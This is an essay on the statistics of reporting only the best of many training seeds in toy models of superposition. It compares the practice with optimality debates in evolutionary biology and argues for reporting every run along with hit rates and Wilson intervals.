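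Averaging the best few per cent of runs is more demanding than showing the single best. Sharma and colleagues averaged the best 50 of 1,000 recurrent networks in their main result on sparsity. All 50 can be hits only if the hit rate is around 5 per cent or more. At 2 per cent, about 30 of the 50 would be misses and would shift the average, although the single best network would almost certainly still be a hit.

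### Dropping the worst of ten

For their two-feature phase diagram, Elhage and colleagues dropped the run with the highest loss out of ten and averaged the other nine. Let s be the probability that a run stalls. On average, 10s of the ten runs stall. The rule removes one of them whenever there is at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)^10. The expected share of stalled runs among the nine is therefore

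(10s − 1 + (1 − s)^10)/9

| Stall rate s | Expected stalled share of the nine | Chance that none of the nine stalled |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 10% | 4% | 74% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% |
| 50% | 44% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | Practically zero |

Dropping the worst run almost eliminates the effect of rare failures on the average but barely reduces that of common ones. Failures are common in the two-feature network without biases, where at least half of small random starts stall. At p = 0.1, a stalled run has a loss of 0.0308 and a successful one 0.0033. If each run has a one-half chance of stalling, the expected average of ten runs is 0.0171, and dropping the worst lowers it only to 0.0156. A reader who knew both losses could work back from this average to a stall rate of about one half. The lowest loss among the same ten runs would be 0.0033 with 99.9 per cent probability, and a reader given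 only that figure could not tell that any runs had stalled.

### Minima that no run has found

When the lowest-loss run is used in place of a derived optimum, as in the network with a ReLU on its hidden layer, how likely is it that every run missed a better configuration?

The number of configurations that exactly one run reached, divided by the number of runs, estimates the probability that the next run will end at a new configuration. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea attributed to Alan Turing. If any one of the runs had come last, its configuration would have been new as long as no other run had reached it. Each configuration seen once accounts for one such run, so the fraction of such runs equals the estimate.

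If six of ten runs end at a hexagon, three at a pentagon and one at a square, the square's estimated hit rate is 10 per cent. With so few runs, this estimate is unreliable. If the run that reached the square had ended at a pentagon instead, the estimate would have been zero, but even a configuration with a true hit rate of 26 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in ten runs.

A new configuration is useful here only if its loss is lower than the best so far. Cordeiro de Amorim proves that run number r beats all earlier runs with probability at most 1/r, whatever the loss function. The runs are interchangeable, so each of the first r runs has the same chance of having the single lowest loss, and these chances cannot add up to more than 1. The second half of any series of runs therefore produces a new best at most half the time. A researcher who sees no improvement between run 500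 and run 1,000 has only weak evidence that nothing better exists.

Cordeiro de Amorim built a stopping rule from the 1/r bound, the Good–Turing estimate and a third bound based on how often the best result recurs. On 34 datasets, with a tolerance of 5 per cent, the rule stopped after a median of 32 restarts, with a median excess of 0.002 per cent over the best value seen in the experiments. On 14 datasets it continued to 40 restarts, where the 1/r bound stops it regardless of the results. This is good performance for clustering, where a tiny excess is harmless, but it is less reassuring for a toy model, in which two configurations can have nearly equal losses and quite different shapes.

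The third bound also has a weakness, which Cordeiro de Amorim acknowledges. It treats the best result as fixed in advance, although the same runs determined which result was best. At least one of 1,000 runs always reaches the best configuration found, so the measured hit rate is never below 0.1 per cent, even if the true rate is one in a million.

### A Bayesian estimate of the number of minima

Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1987), in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, start from an assumption about what is likely before any run. They treat every possible number of minima as equally probable, and likewise every way of dividing the starting points among their basins of attraction. If n runs have then found w different minima, their results are:

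- expected total number of minima: w(n − 1)/(n − w − 2)
- probability that the next run finds a new one: w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1))
- probability that the runs have found them all: the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w

| Runs | Minima found | Expected total | Next run finds a new one | All found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 3 | 5.4 | 13% | 25% |
| 100 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.1% | 89% |
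| 1,000 | 3 | 3.01 | 0.001% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20.4 | 0.04% | 66% |

These formulas depend only on n and w, so they give a 13 per cent chance of a new minimum whether ten runs divide 8–1–1 or 4–3–3 among three minima. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is 20 per cent for the first division and zero for the second.

One of Boender and Rinnooy Kan's rules is to stop when the expected total number of minima rounds to the number already found. For w minima found, this takes about 2w² + 3w + 2 runs, which is 29 for three minima and 862 for 20. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020) criticises Bayesian rules of this kind because they can require more runs than the square of the number of minima found.

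Even this many runs may be too few. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) applied the expected-total formula to a physical problem with six minima. The rule would require 92 runs, but about a third of random searches would still miss at least one minimum. A single minimum that only 1 or 2 per cent of starts reach could explain this. Boender and Rinnooy Kan saw similar behaviour in their tests, where finding one more minimum took roughly twice as many runs each time.

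In toy models, it is also hard to tell whether two runs have found the same minimum. Gradient descent only approaches a minimum, so final losses differ in their last digits. A program that compared them exactly would count every run as a new configuration, and the Good–Turing estimate would be 100 per cent. Comparing the weights directly can also count one configuration as several, because its features can be relabelled. In the six-feature network, there are 72 ways to drop one feature and arrange the other five around a pentagon, even after ignoring rotations and reflections. If 200 runs all ended at pentagons and nobody matched the labels, about 12 of the 72 versions would appear exactly once. The estimated chance of a new configuration would then be 6 per cent, although all 200 runs had found the same one.

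### Optima outside the reach of the starting weights

The textbook section *Local Search* states that a method that sometimes finds a solution will always find one if it is restarted randomly and given enough time. "Sometimes" implies that q is above zero. If no starting weights in the chosen distribution lead to the optimum, q is zero and the best-of-N formula gives zero for every N.

The two-feature network without biases is an extreme example. If a researcher draws small starting weights that are all positive, all 1,000 runs at p = 0.1 end at the local minimum (0.71, 0.71), even though [1, −1] has about a tenth of the loss. No configuration appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. The Bayesian probability that there are no other minima is 99.8 per cent.

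Boender and Rinnooy Kan allow any distribution of starting points, but they measure the size of each basin under that distribution, so their estimates cover only the minima that the chosen starts can reach. Neubauer and Assis came close to having starts that could not reach a minimum. At a sparsity of 0.993, none of their 200 runs from noisy squares reached the better hexagon. If those runs had ended at four different configurations, the Bayesian probability that they had found every minimum would still have been 90 per cent.

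### Selection by loss and selection by agreement

A researcher can select the run with the lowest loss or the run closest to the predicted configuration. If the prediction is correct and at least one run reaches that configuration, both rules select it. They differ when the prediction is wrong. Some of the student networks that Şimşek and colleagues trained reached a lower loss than the predicted configuration, and selecting by loss reveals this. Selecting the run closest to the prediction would hide those lower-loss runs if another run happened to match the prediction.

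Choosing the seed that best agrees with the theory also inflates the measured agreement. Suppose a score for similarity to the theory is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of ten seeds will score about 0.75 on average, even if the theory has no bearing on how training ends.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) openly selected seeds by their agreement with a cluster the researchers had chosen. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct their input from a few active neurons, on artificial clusters of points in a plane. They then scored how well the points that activate a group of neurons match the chosen cluster, with 1 being a perfect match. For each setting they trained ten seeds and showed the highest-scoring one in the main figures. For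 a cluster surrounded by others, the score rose from 0.405 with one neuron to 0.887 when they required seven neurons to be active together.

They say they kept the lowest-loss run because their proofs are constructive: the theorems show that suitable neurons can exist, and one good network is enough to illustrate that. They also say the theorems do not show whether training finds such neurons. The evidence about typical training is in an appendix, which gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten seeds. The seed changed the scores substantially but not the overall trends.

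In larger networks, researchers face a similar choice between selecting by training loss and selecting by accuracy on new data. Inan, Liu and Shehu (2024), in *Beyond Single-Model Views for Deep Learning*, object to judging a training method by a single final or lowest-loss network. From each of several runs, they collect one group of networks with the lowest loss and another with the best test score, then check statistically whether the groups differ. This comparison measures how much the selection rule matters, and it requires keeping more than one network.

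### Near-ties, noise and unfinished runs

Choosing a run by its loss is independent of the theory only if the losses clearly separate the runs, which they may not do near a transition. When two configurations differ in loss by a fraction of a per cent, a researcher may reasonably call them tied, and can then choose which one to show by how well it agrees with the theory.

Keeping only the lowest-loss run has a different effect when two solutions have nearly equal loss. Suppose that 80 per cent of runs end at a pentagon and 20 per cent at two opposite pairs, throughout a range of sparsity in which their loss curves cross. With 20 runs per setting, at least one run ends at the pairs 99 per cent of the time. The best run therefore switches abruptly from the pentagon to the pairs at the crossing, even though most runs end at a pentagon on both sides of it.

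Noise in the measured loss can also determine which network ranks first. In the two-feature network at p = 0.1, [1, −1] makes errors only when both features are active, which happens about ten times in a batch of 1,024 inputs. The standard error of the loss on one such batch is 0.0016, about half of the true loss of 0.0033. If 1,000 identical networks each had their own batch, the luckiest batches would contain only about two inputs with both features active. The lowest measured loss would be less than half the true value, and the selected network would be no better than the others. Testing every network on the same large set of inputs mostly avoids this. Reducing the standard error to 1 per cent of the loss takes about 2.4 million inputs.

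Sharma and colleagues ranked their networks by a running average of the loss, which is about as noisy as a plain average of 200 batches. The running average also includes losses from earlier in training, so a network that has just reached a better configuration is at a disadvantage.

Choosing the best seed cannot fix errors caused by unfinished training. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy model of superposition with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions. Every feature can have its own dimension, so the features have no reason to overlap. But after 1,500 steps, about 8 per cent of the features appeared to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82 per cent at 0.99. After 8,000 steps none were, and the loss was close to zero. At a sparsity of 0.99, each feature is active in only one input in 100, so each training step gives the network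 little information about it. Keeping the best of the three seeds at 1,500 steps would not have helped much if all three needed more training.

Bal noticed the problem because the correct answer was known, and then gave the affected settings more steps. The near-zero loss confirms that this was the right correction. The same procedure is riskier when the theory is in doubt. If researchers extend only the runs that disagree with a prediction, runs that agree by accident go unchecked, and the final results agree with the theory more often than they should.

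The number of seeds can depend on the theory in the same way. Suppose a researcher keeps adding seeds until the lowest loss equals the derived one. The researcher still ranks the runs by loss, but the derivation determines when the search ends. If the hit rate q is above zero, the search always ends in a match, after 1/q runs on average. A hit rate of 1 per cent then leads to the same published network as a hit rate of 90 per cent, and a reader could distinguish them only by the number of runs, about 100 for the first and one or two for the second.

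## What a match between the best run and the derived optimum supports

Suppose a researcher trains the two-feature network from 1,000 seeds at each of many levels of sparsity and importance. At every level, the run with the lowest loss ends close to the configuration that the calculation ranks first. The researcher might take this result as support for any of five claims:

- The derived configuration exists and has the calculated loss.
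- No other configuration has a lower loss.
- Training can reach the derived configuration.
- Training usually reaches it.
- The best configuration changes at the calculated sparsity or importance.

The runs are good evidence for some of these claims, but they are unnecessary for the claim about the calculated loss and almost irrelevant to the claim about what training usually does.

### Claims about the loss function

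A researcher can check whether the derived configuration has the calculated loss without any training, by putting the weights [1, −1] into the network and measuring the loss on a large set of inputs. This would expose a mistake in the algebra, such as a missing factor of two, even if no run ever ended at these weights.

It is harder to determine whether another configuration has a lower loss, and the runs do test this. The calculation usually compares only a few candidates, and any run could end at a better configuration that isn't among them. Şimşek and colleagues found such a case when their larger students reached a lower loss than the derived configuration.

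The strength of this test depends on how likely the runs were to find a better configuration if one exists. If only one run in 10,000 led to it, there would be a 90 per cent chance that all 1,000 runs missed it. If the chosen starting weights never led to it, no number of runs would find it. The match therefore supports only the claim that no configuration these starts reach reasonably often has a lower loss. Once there are many seeds, changing the range of starting weights or the step sizes may widen the search more than adding seeds with the same settings.

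Best-of-N results are also good evidence about where the optimum changes. The calculated boundary between storing and dropping the second feature has no adjustable constants, so the best runs could contradict it anywhere on the map. But typical runs may switch later, if most still end at the old configuration once another configuration has a lower loss. In the five-feature experiment, some of Elhage and colleagues' networks stayed at the pentagon after two pairs of opposite vectors had a lower loss, so such a lag is possible there.

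### Claims about training

One hit from random starting weights is enough to show that training can reach the derived configuration from at least one start. A run that begins at that configuration and stays there, like some of those by Neubauer and Assis, shows only that training does not leave it. The difference matters because an optimum can be out of reach. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik, 2008) discusses the example of kangaroos, which move by leaping. Even if running on two legs would serve them better, they are very unlikely to evolve it, because the first changes in that direction would make them worse at moving. A calculation that gave running as the optimum would be correct but of little interest.

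A match between the best run and the derived optimum gives no real support to the claim that most runs reach that optimum. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, which is one it would very probably have failed if it were false. Suppose the claim is false because only 1 per cent of runs reach the optimum. The best of 1,000 runs would still match the derivation with a probability of 99.996 per cent, so the claim would fail this test only about four times in 100,000.

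A hit rate of 90 per cent also makes a match practically certain. *Adaptationism and Optimality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a method Baum and Donoghue proposed for comparing rival hypotheses in biology. They divide the probability that a trait would have evolved through selection for a particular role by the probability that it would have evolved without such selection. The same kind of ratio can compare hit rates of 90 and 1 per cent. If the best of 1,000 runs matches, the ratio is 1.00004, so the match hardly favours either rate. If the researcher does a single run and it matches, the ratio is 90.

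As the number of runs grows, a match becomes stronger evidence that no better solution exists but weaker evidence that training usually succeeds. The table shows both effects for a rate of 1 per cent.

| Number of runs | Chance of finding a better configuration, if 1% of runs reach it | Chance that no run matches, if 1% of runs reach the derived optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
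| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.004% |

A researcher who has trained several networks can test what training usually does without more computing, by reporting every run instead of only the best. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks and all ten reach the derived optimum. With a hit rate of 50 per cent, this would happen about once in 1,000 attempts, so ten hits are strong evidence that most runs succeed. If the researcher reports only the best of the ten, a hit rate of 50 per cent would produce the same published result 99.9 per cent of the time, so the report leaves out nearly all the evidence about typical training.

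Other tests in research on superposition have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for a network's features. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

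### Testing optimality in biology

Evolutionary biologists have long argued about a similar comparison. An optimality model calculates which form of a trait would give an organism the greatest reproductive success, and researchers compare that form with real organisms. *Optimality Explanations* describes this kind of explanation as assuming that the locally optimal strategy is the equilibrium of the evolving population. The corresponding assumption for a neural network is that training ends at the derived optimum.

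Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, separated three claims about a trait. The weakest is that natural selection played some role in its evolution, and the second is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is a sufficient explanation and that the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the alternatives available to that population. They argued that a match between the model's prediction and the population average supports at most the second claim.

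An average can match a prediction even when the individuals do not. Suppose a model predicts that animals should dig a nest 40 per cent of the time and take over another's nest 60 per cent of the time. A population shows this mix if every animal digs 40 per cent of the time, but also if 40 per cent of the animals always dig and the others never do. Each individual follows the predicted strategy only in the first case.

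Toy models contain a geometric example of the same problem. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that a feature takes up by

D = |W|² / Σ(Ŵ·Wⱼ)²

where W is the feature's vector, Ŵ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the features, including the feature itself. Two opposite vectors of length 1 take up half a dimension each, since 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Five features can share three dimensions as a triangle with one further point above it and one below. The average is then 3/5 of a dimension per feature, but no feature has this value. The three in the triangle have 2/3 each, and the other two have 1/2. Elhage and colleagues accordingly found features at 2/3 and 1/2 in their trained networks where they might have expected a group at 3/5.

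Orzack and Sober therefore required two kinds of evidence for optimality. The model's numerical prediction must agree with the data within sampling error, and repeated measurements must show that individuals fit the prediction equally well. After looking at hundreds of studies, they found only two sets that provided both.

One set was about digger wasps, whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. Each female makes about 12 such decisions in a life of six weeks. In a New Hampshire population, the predicted mix of behaviours agreed with the observed one, and individual females did not differ significantly. Orzack and Sober concluded that it was reasonable to regard the behaviour there as optimal. The same model did not fit a population in Michigan. Even in New Hampshire, the test had limited power to detect differences between individuals, because a wasp that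 digs half the time on average will often dig anywhere from three to nine times in 12 decisions.

The other set compared 12 strains of a parasitic wasp with models of the sex ratio a mother should produce among her offspring. The models correctly predicted the direction of the trends for most strains but got the numbers wrong, and some strains fitted better than others. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was important but that the evidence did not support optimality.

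They also objected to judging agreement by eye. Two textbooks described the same wasp sex-ratio data as a very close fit to the prediction, while another biologist saw "a great deal of scatter" in it. Readers who compare the colours of a theoretical phase diagram with those of one made from trained networks have the same difficulty, because nobody has said in advance how large a difference would count as a failure.

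Best-of-N reporting is further from Orzack and Sober's standard than a population average, because an average at least includes the organisms that fit the model badly. Best-of-N reporting is like observing 1,000 wasps and publishing only the behaviour of the one with the most offspring.

### Brandon and Rausher's objections

Brandon and Rausher (1996) criticised the proposed test in *Testing adaptationism*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* explains, they considered local optimality a separate claim from the importance of natural selection, so they did not want biologists to use optimality models to test that importance. They called the use of these models "theft" because they thought the models were incompatible with universal features of organisms' biology.

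Orzack and Sober pointed out that selection can be a sufficient explanation of a population's traits without making them optimal. Toy networks show that this distinction is real. In the two-feature network without biases, gradient descent with exact gradients follows only the slope of the loss, so the loss and the starting weights explain the whole path of a run. Yet if both weights start small and positive, the run ends at (0.71, 0.71), where the loss is far above its lowest value.

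Another of Brandon and Rausher's objections was about when an explanation should begin. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, illustrates it with three variants of a trait. The fittest variant is rare and disappears by chance, and selection then spreads the second fittest through the population. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the account begins after that loss, but not if it begins when all three variants existed, because chance removed the one that selection would have favoured.

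The same ambiguity arises in a six-feature network when one output dies early in training and the other five features form a pentagon. Training has found a good arrangement for the remaining features if we judge it from the moment the output died, but it has missed the hexagon if we judge it from the starting weights. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting the assessment when all the relevant variants exist. A hit rate applies a similar rule by counting every run from its starting weights, including runs in which an output dies at the first step.

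Brandon and Rausher also disagreed with Orzack and Sober about how to compare the accuracy of a selection-only model with that of a model that adds influences such as chance and genetic constraints. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the related concern that the more complex model usually fits better, partly because it can fit accidents in the data. This is less of a problem for the smallest toy networks. A model of the two-feature network that includes the starting weights has no constants to fit, and it predicts that at least half of small random starts stall. A model based only on the lowest loss predicts that none do. Counting the runs that reach the optimum would distinguish the two models, but the best of 1,000 runs would look the same under both.

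Orzack and Sober replied to the criticism in 1996 and kept optimality models in their test. In their view, biologists should test such models to find out whether a trait is optimal, rather than decide beforehand. They had already answered the charge that the models ignore biology in their 1994 paper. Genetic constraints can prevent an optimum, but no general argument shows that they always do, and some constraints are irrelevant to whether a given trait is optimal. For example, elephants' inability to fly from predators does not prevent some other trait of theirs from being locally optimal.

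This is a good reply to anyone who rejects optimality models altogether. It does not answer the part of the objection that matters most for neural networks, which is that selection can drive a process without bringing it to the optimum.

### Where the comparison with seeds holds and where it fails

With seeds, as with organisms, a summary can agree with the optimum while most individuals do not, and only data on individuals can show this. Orzack and Sober warned that studying too few individuals makes them look more alike than they are, which favours the optimality model. Running too few seeds can have the same effect. Five hits in five runs may seem to show that training is reliable, but a hit rate of 60 per cent produces this result 8 per cent of the time.

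The comparison with natural selection does not hold for the process that produces the optimum. Organisms compete, and those with a better trait leave more descendants, so the trait can be expected to spread. Training runs do not compete with each other, and a run that finds the hexagon has no effect on one that is stuck at a pentagon. In best-of-N reporting, the researcher removes the worse runs after training is over. A match in the best run therefore cannot be evidence that training itself eliminates poor configurations.

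Toy networks are also much easier to test. A biologist has to estimate how a trait affects reproductive success, and a mismatch may mean that the estimate is wrong. A researcher who builds a toy network chooses the loss and can calculate it for any weights, so a mistaken loss function cannot explain why a run ends above the loss of the derived configuration.

Seeds are also easier to sample than biological traits, because a training script defines exactly which starting weights are possible and how likely each is. Orzack and Sober hoped that 40 or 50 well-designed studies would be enough to judge whether most traits are optimal. Zhang points out that nobody had carried out this project 28 years later, and argues that nobody could draw a representative sample for it. Biologists do not agree on what counts as one trait, and they have not yet identified many of the traits the sample should cover.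 The traits they have studied also reflect their interests and funding.

Zhang's difficulty also applies to the question of whether toy networks in general reach their optima. Researchers choose toy models that are easy to draw or solve, and there is no list of all the networks they might have chosen. A hit rate for one network and one training procedure is well defined, but an average over published toy models would partly measure what researchers like to study.

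### The defence of best-of-N reporting

A researcher can reply that the theory was only about optima. Potochnik makes a similar defence of optimality models in biology by distinguishing two uses. In the strong use, a biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on a trait, so the trait should be at the predicted optimum. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model describes selection's influence. Other influences may keep the trait away from the optimum without refuting the model. Potochnik argues that biologists usually intend the weak use, since they put more effort into testing a model's assumptions than whether the trait is optimal.

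This defence succeeds for several of the results on superposition. Elhage and colleagues describe their main contribution as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in neural networks, and one trained network is enough to show that it can. Whether two loss curves cross also depends only on the loss function, no matter how rarely training follows the crossing.

But under the weak use, a best-of-N match can confirm very little. In biology, the effect of a trait on reproduction is uncertain, so researchers have much to test even without claiming optimality. In a toy network, the loss is known, and the only open question about the optimum is whether the list of candidates is complete. A researcher who adopts only the weak use can keep the derivation but cannot conclude anything about what training does.

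Papers often switch between the two uses. Elhage and colleagues introduce their phase diagrams with a claim about training, suggesting that there are "three outcomes for a feature when we train a model". They then compare the trained and theoretical diagrams and conclude that the optimal configuration changes abruptly, which is a claim about the loss function. They averaged nine of ten runs at each point, so their evidence does bear on training. If they had plotted only the best runs, their data would not have been enough to support the claim about training.

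Starting with the optimum also has a practical argument in its favor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the equivalent position in biology methodological adaptationism, the view that looking first for adaptation is an efficient way to study a trait, even if selection turns out not to explain it. Researchers can similarly compare runs with the derived optimum to see which have stalled and by how much, but only if they look at the stalled runs as well as the best one.

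#### Stalled runs as a fault of the optimiser

A second defence is that gradient descent causes the stalled runs, and that better training or more width would remove them. Good evidence supports this in some networks. Student networks with two or more spare neurons never stalled in Safran and Shamir's experiments, and adding biases to the two-feature network turns its local minimum into a saddle.

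Other networks behave differently. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that one small teacher produces local minima in students of every width from three neurons up, and Holzmüller and Steinwart found data on which wider networks stall more often. Whether a change removes the stalled runs therefore depends on the network, and researchers have to measure the effect of the change.

Biologists who believe that most traits are optimal similarly expect new mutations to remove genetic constraints in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requires the right mutations to appear while the environment stays stable, and that how often both happen is an empirical question. For a network, the corresponding question is whether people actually use the improved training procedure. If a tenfold increase in training time raises the hit rate from 5 to 90 per cent, the theory predicts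 the results of the longer training but still fails for networks trained for the usual time.

The argument can also make a prediction untestable, if a match counts as confirmation and every miss is blamed on the optimiser. Orzack and Sober met the same argument in biology, where researchers explained a mismatch by saying that they had misunderstood the constraints on the trait. They accepted this explanation only if the new constraints had independent support and, once these were included, individuals no longer differed in how well they fit the prediction. In a toy network, this would mean identifying the cause of the stalled runs, such as dead outputs, and changing the procedure to remove it. A new set of seeds should then reach the derived optimum consistently.

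#### The similarity of typical solutions

Another defence is that, as Elhage and colleagues remark, typical solutions were often similar to the best of 1,000. If this is true of most runs, selection changed little. But they selected the best runs partly because these showed more structure, so typical networks must have shown less of the structure the figure was meant to illustrate.

Similarity also depends on what a researcher compares. Safran and Shamir's stalled students had outputs very similar to those of perfect copies of their teachers, but the students' reversed neurons are a large difference to anyone who studies what individual neurons do. A report that typical solutions are similar is informative only if it gives the measure of similarity and the share of runs that meet it.

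### Networks that developers train only once

The difference between the best run and a typical one matters most when a network is trained only once. Developers usually train a large language model once at full size, because a second run would cost about as much as the first. If a theory correctly describes the best of 1,000 runs but only 1 per cent of runs reach that solution, a single run has a 99 per cent chance of reaching a different one.

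Developers use many smaller runs to help choose the settings for a large model. This form of selection may raise the hit rate by leading them to a better training procedure, but developers cannot use it to predict which seed will be lucky at full size.

The hit rate for a whole network is probably the wrong measure for a large model, however. A network with thousands of features will almost never have all of them in the best arrangement, and a theory could still be useful if it predicts where most of them end up. Elhage and colleagues did an experiment that comes closer to this question. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at different sparsities, and calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature took up. Many features clustered at values that correspond to simple shapes:

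| Fraction of a dimension | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron |
| 2/3 | Triangle |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair |
| 2/5 | Pentagon |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism, two squares twisted against each other |

The paper mentions no selection of runs for this experiment, and each network supplies 400 observations instead of one, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary training than the best of 1,000 small networks. It supports the claim that training often produces these shapes, but it does not show that the networks reached their lowest loss. A network might put features into opposite pairs at a sparsity where pentagons would give a lower loss.

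They had a theoretical reason to expect such shapes. Minimising the loss amounts to spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible, provided that the stored features all have vectors of length 1, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time. This resembles the Thomson problem of finding the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons on a sphere, and several of the shapes in the table are known solutions to it. But the Thomson problem, too, concerns only the best arrangement, not how often a particular process finds it.

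Some practical questions are about differences between runs, so researchers cannot answer them by studying only the best network. For example, Elhage and colleagues ask whether neurons that respond to several features would respond to the same groups of features in separately trained networks. If the groupings were random, researchers could detect such neurons by comparing networks. The experiments suggested that correlations between features strongly influence the groupings, which would make this method less reliable.

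The same uncertainty affects adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes. They suggested that an attack on one network might also work on another if correlations in the data lead both to arrange their features the same way. A security team with one deployed model needs to know how likely that model's arrangement is, and the lowest-loss network from another laboratory may arrange its features differently.

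### Final weights and their training history

Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers should not explain a network from its final weights alone. She compares this to explaining an animal's traits without considering evolution. A structure in a trained network may look useful but be a side effect of training, or a remnant of something that was useful only earlier in training.

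In Guo and colleagues' networks, for example, the negative biases of ignored features are a defect that training could not correct. A researcher who saw only the final weights might think these biases were useful, because negative biases often help a toy model by removing small amounts of interference between features. Comparing them with the derived optimum would show that they are wrong, and the training history shows how they became wrong.

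Saphra describes a case in which the final weights fit two explanations. Saphra's co-authors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the trained networks formed distinct clusters, which handled new kinds of data differently. The team suspected that the runs had entered different basins of the loss, but one cluster might instead have consisted of slower runs that would later join the other. They examined checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Networks near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supported the idea that they were trapped. Some other networks did move to the better cluster.

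A stalled run in a toy model raises the same question of whether more training would lower the loss. In the two-feature network at p = 0.1, a run that reaches a loss of about 0.031 stays there without biases but eventually improves with them. Checkpoints at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps could show whether the weights are still moving away from the saddle. If they are, the run counts as failing to reach the optimum in the original training time, but not in a longer one.

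Claims about why a network has its final configuration benefit most from a training history, but Saphra does not claim that every result needs one. A researcher can establish from the final weights that a neuron responds to a certain property, and showing what causes a behaviour requires an intervention. By the same reasoning, calculating the hexagon's loss requires no checkpoints.

Checkpoints from the lowest-loss run do not replace runs from other seeds, because choosing a run by its final loss also selects its training history. That run may have avoided a plateau that delayed most of the others, and its checkpoints would then be misleading about how training normally proceeds. For a large model that developers trained only once, saved checkpoints may be the only evidence of how training proceeded. They can show that the network spent a long time on a plateau before its loss fell, but not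 how many runs from other seeds would have left that plateau before training ended.

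## Reporting that tests a prediction about training

A test of a claim about what training usually does has to measure the hit rate. This requires few changes to the usual experiment. The researcher decides in advance what counts as a hit, does a fixed number of training runs and reports all of them.

### A hit rate and its uncertainty

Suppose a researcher trains a toy network from 200 seeds and 140 runs end at the derived optimum, a measured hit rate of 70 per cent. Another 200 seeds would probably give a slightly different rate, so the researcher also needs a range of true rates that fit the result.

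The Wilson interval is a common choice. If the true rate is q, the share of hits in n runs has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). The 95 per cent Wilson interval contains every q for which the measured share lies within 1.96 standard deviations of q. For 140 hits in 200 runs, it extends from 63 to 76 per cent.

This result supports a prediction that most runs succeed and contradicts a prediction that nine in ten do. It would also contradict the calculation that at most half of small random starts can reach [1, −1] in the two-feature network without biases. If the true rate were 50 per cent, fewer than one in ten million experiments would produce 140 or more hits.

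Under best-of-N reporting, a paper would report only one network from the same 200 runs, and that network would match the derivation. The chance of getting at least one match in 200 runs is below 5 per cent only if the hit rate is below 0.03 per cent, so a reader could conclude no more than that the rate is probably between 0.03 and 100 per cent.

| Runs | Hits | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
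| 10 | 7 | 40–89% |
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% |
| 200 | 140 | 63–76% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67–73% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

A more familiar interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses it for average scores over independent seeds. This interval fails for hit rates when all the runs succeed or all fail. If ten out of ten runs succeed, σ is zero and the interval contains only 100 per cent, while the Wilson interval is 72 to 100 per cent.

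### Publishing every run

Publishing the final weights and loss of every run lets readers check the number of hits or apply a different definition of a hit. Neubauer and Assis published the weights from all their runs and the complete training settings, and saved 50 snapshots of each run. Readers can use these to calculate each polygon's share, which the paper's text does not give.

Toy models are small enough to store easily. Elhage and colleagues' networks with ten features and five neurons each have 50 weights and ten biases, so a thousand of them would fit in about 240 kilobytes.

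When outcomes fall into two groups, an average can hide the split that a list of runs would show. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The question examples fitted both the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler rule based on word order. The researchers then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different results. Most networks with three layers got about 70 per cent of these right. With six layers, most of the 80 runs got all of them right and some got none. An average of 70 per cent could come from either pattern.

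Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped suddenly, while the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below the size at which most did. A toy model can similarly have one size at which training can reach the derived optimum and a larger size at which it usually does, and best-of-N reporting can find only the smaller size.

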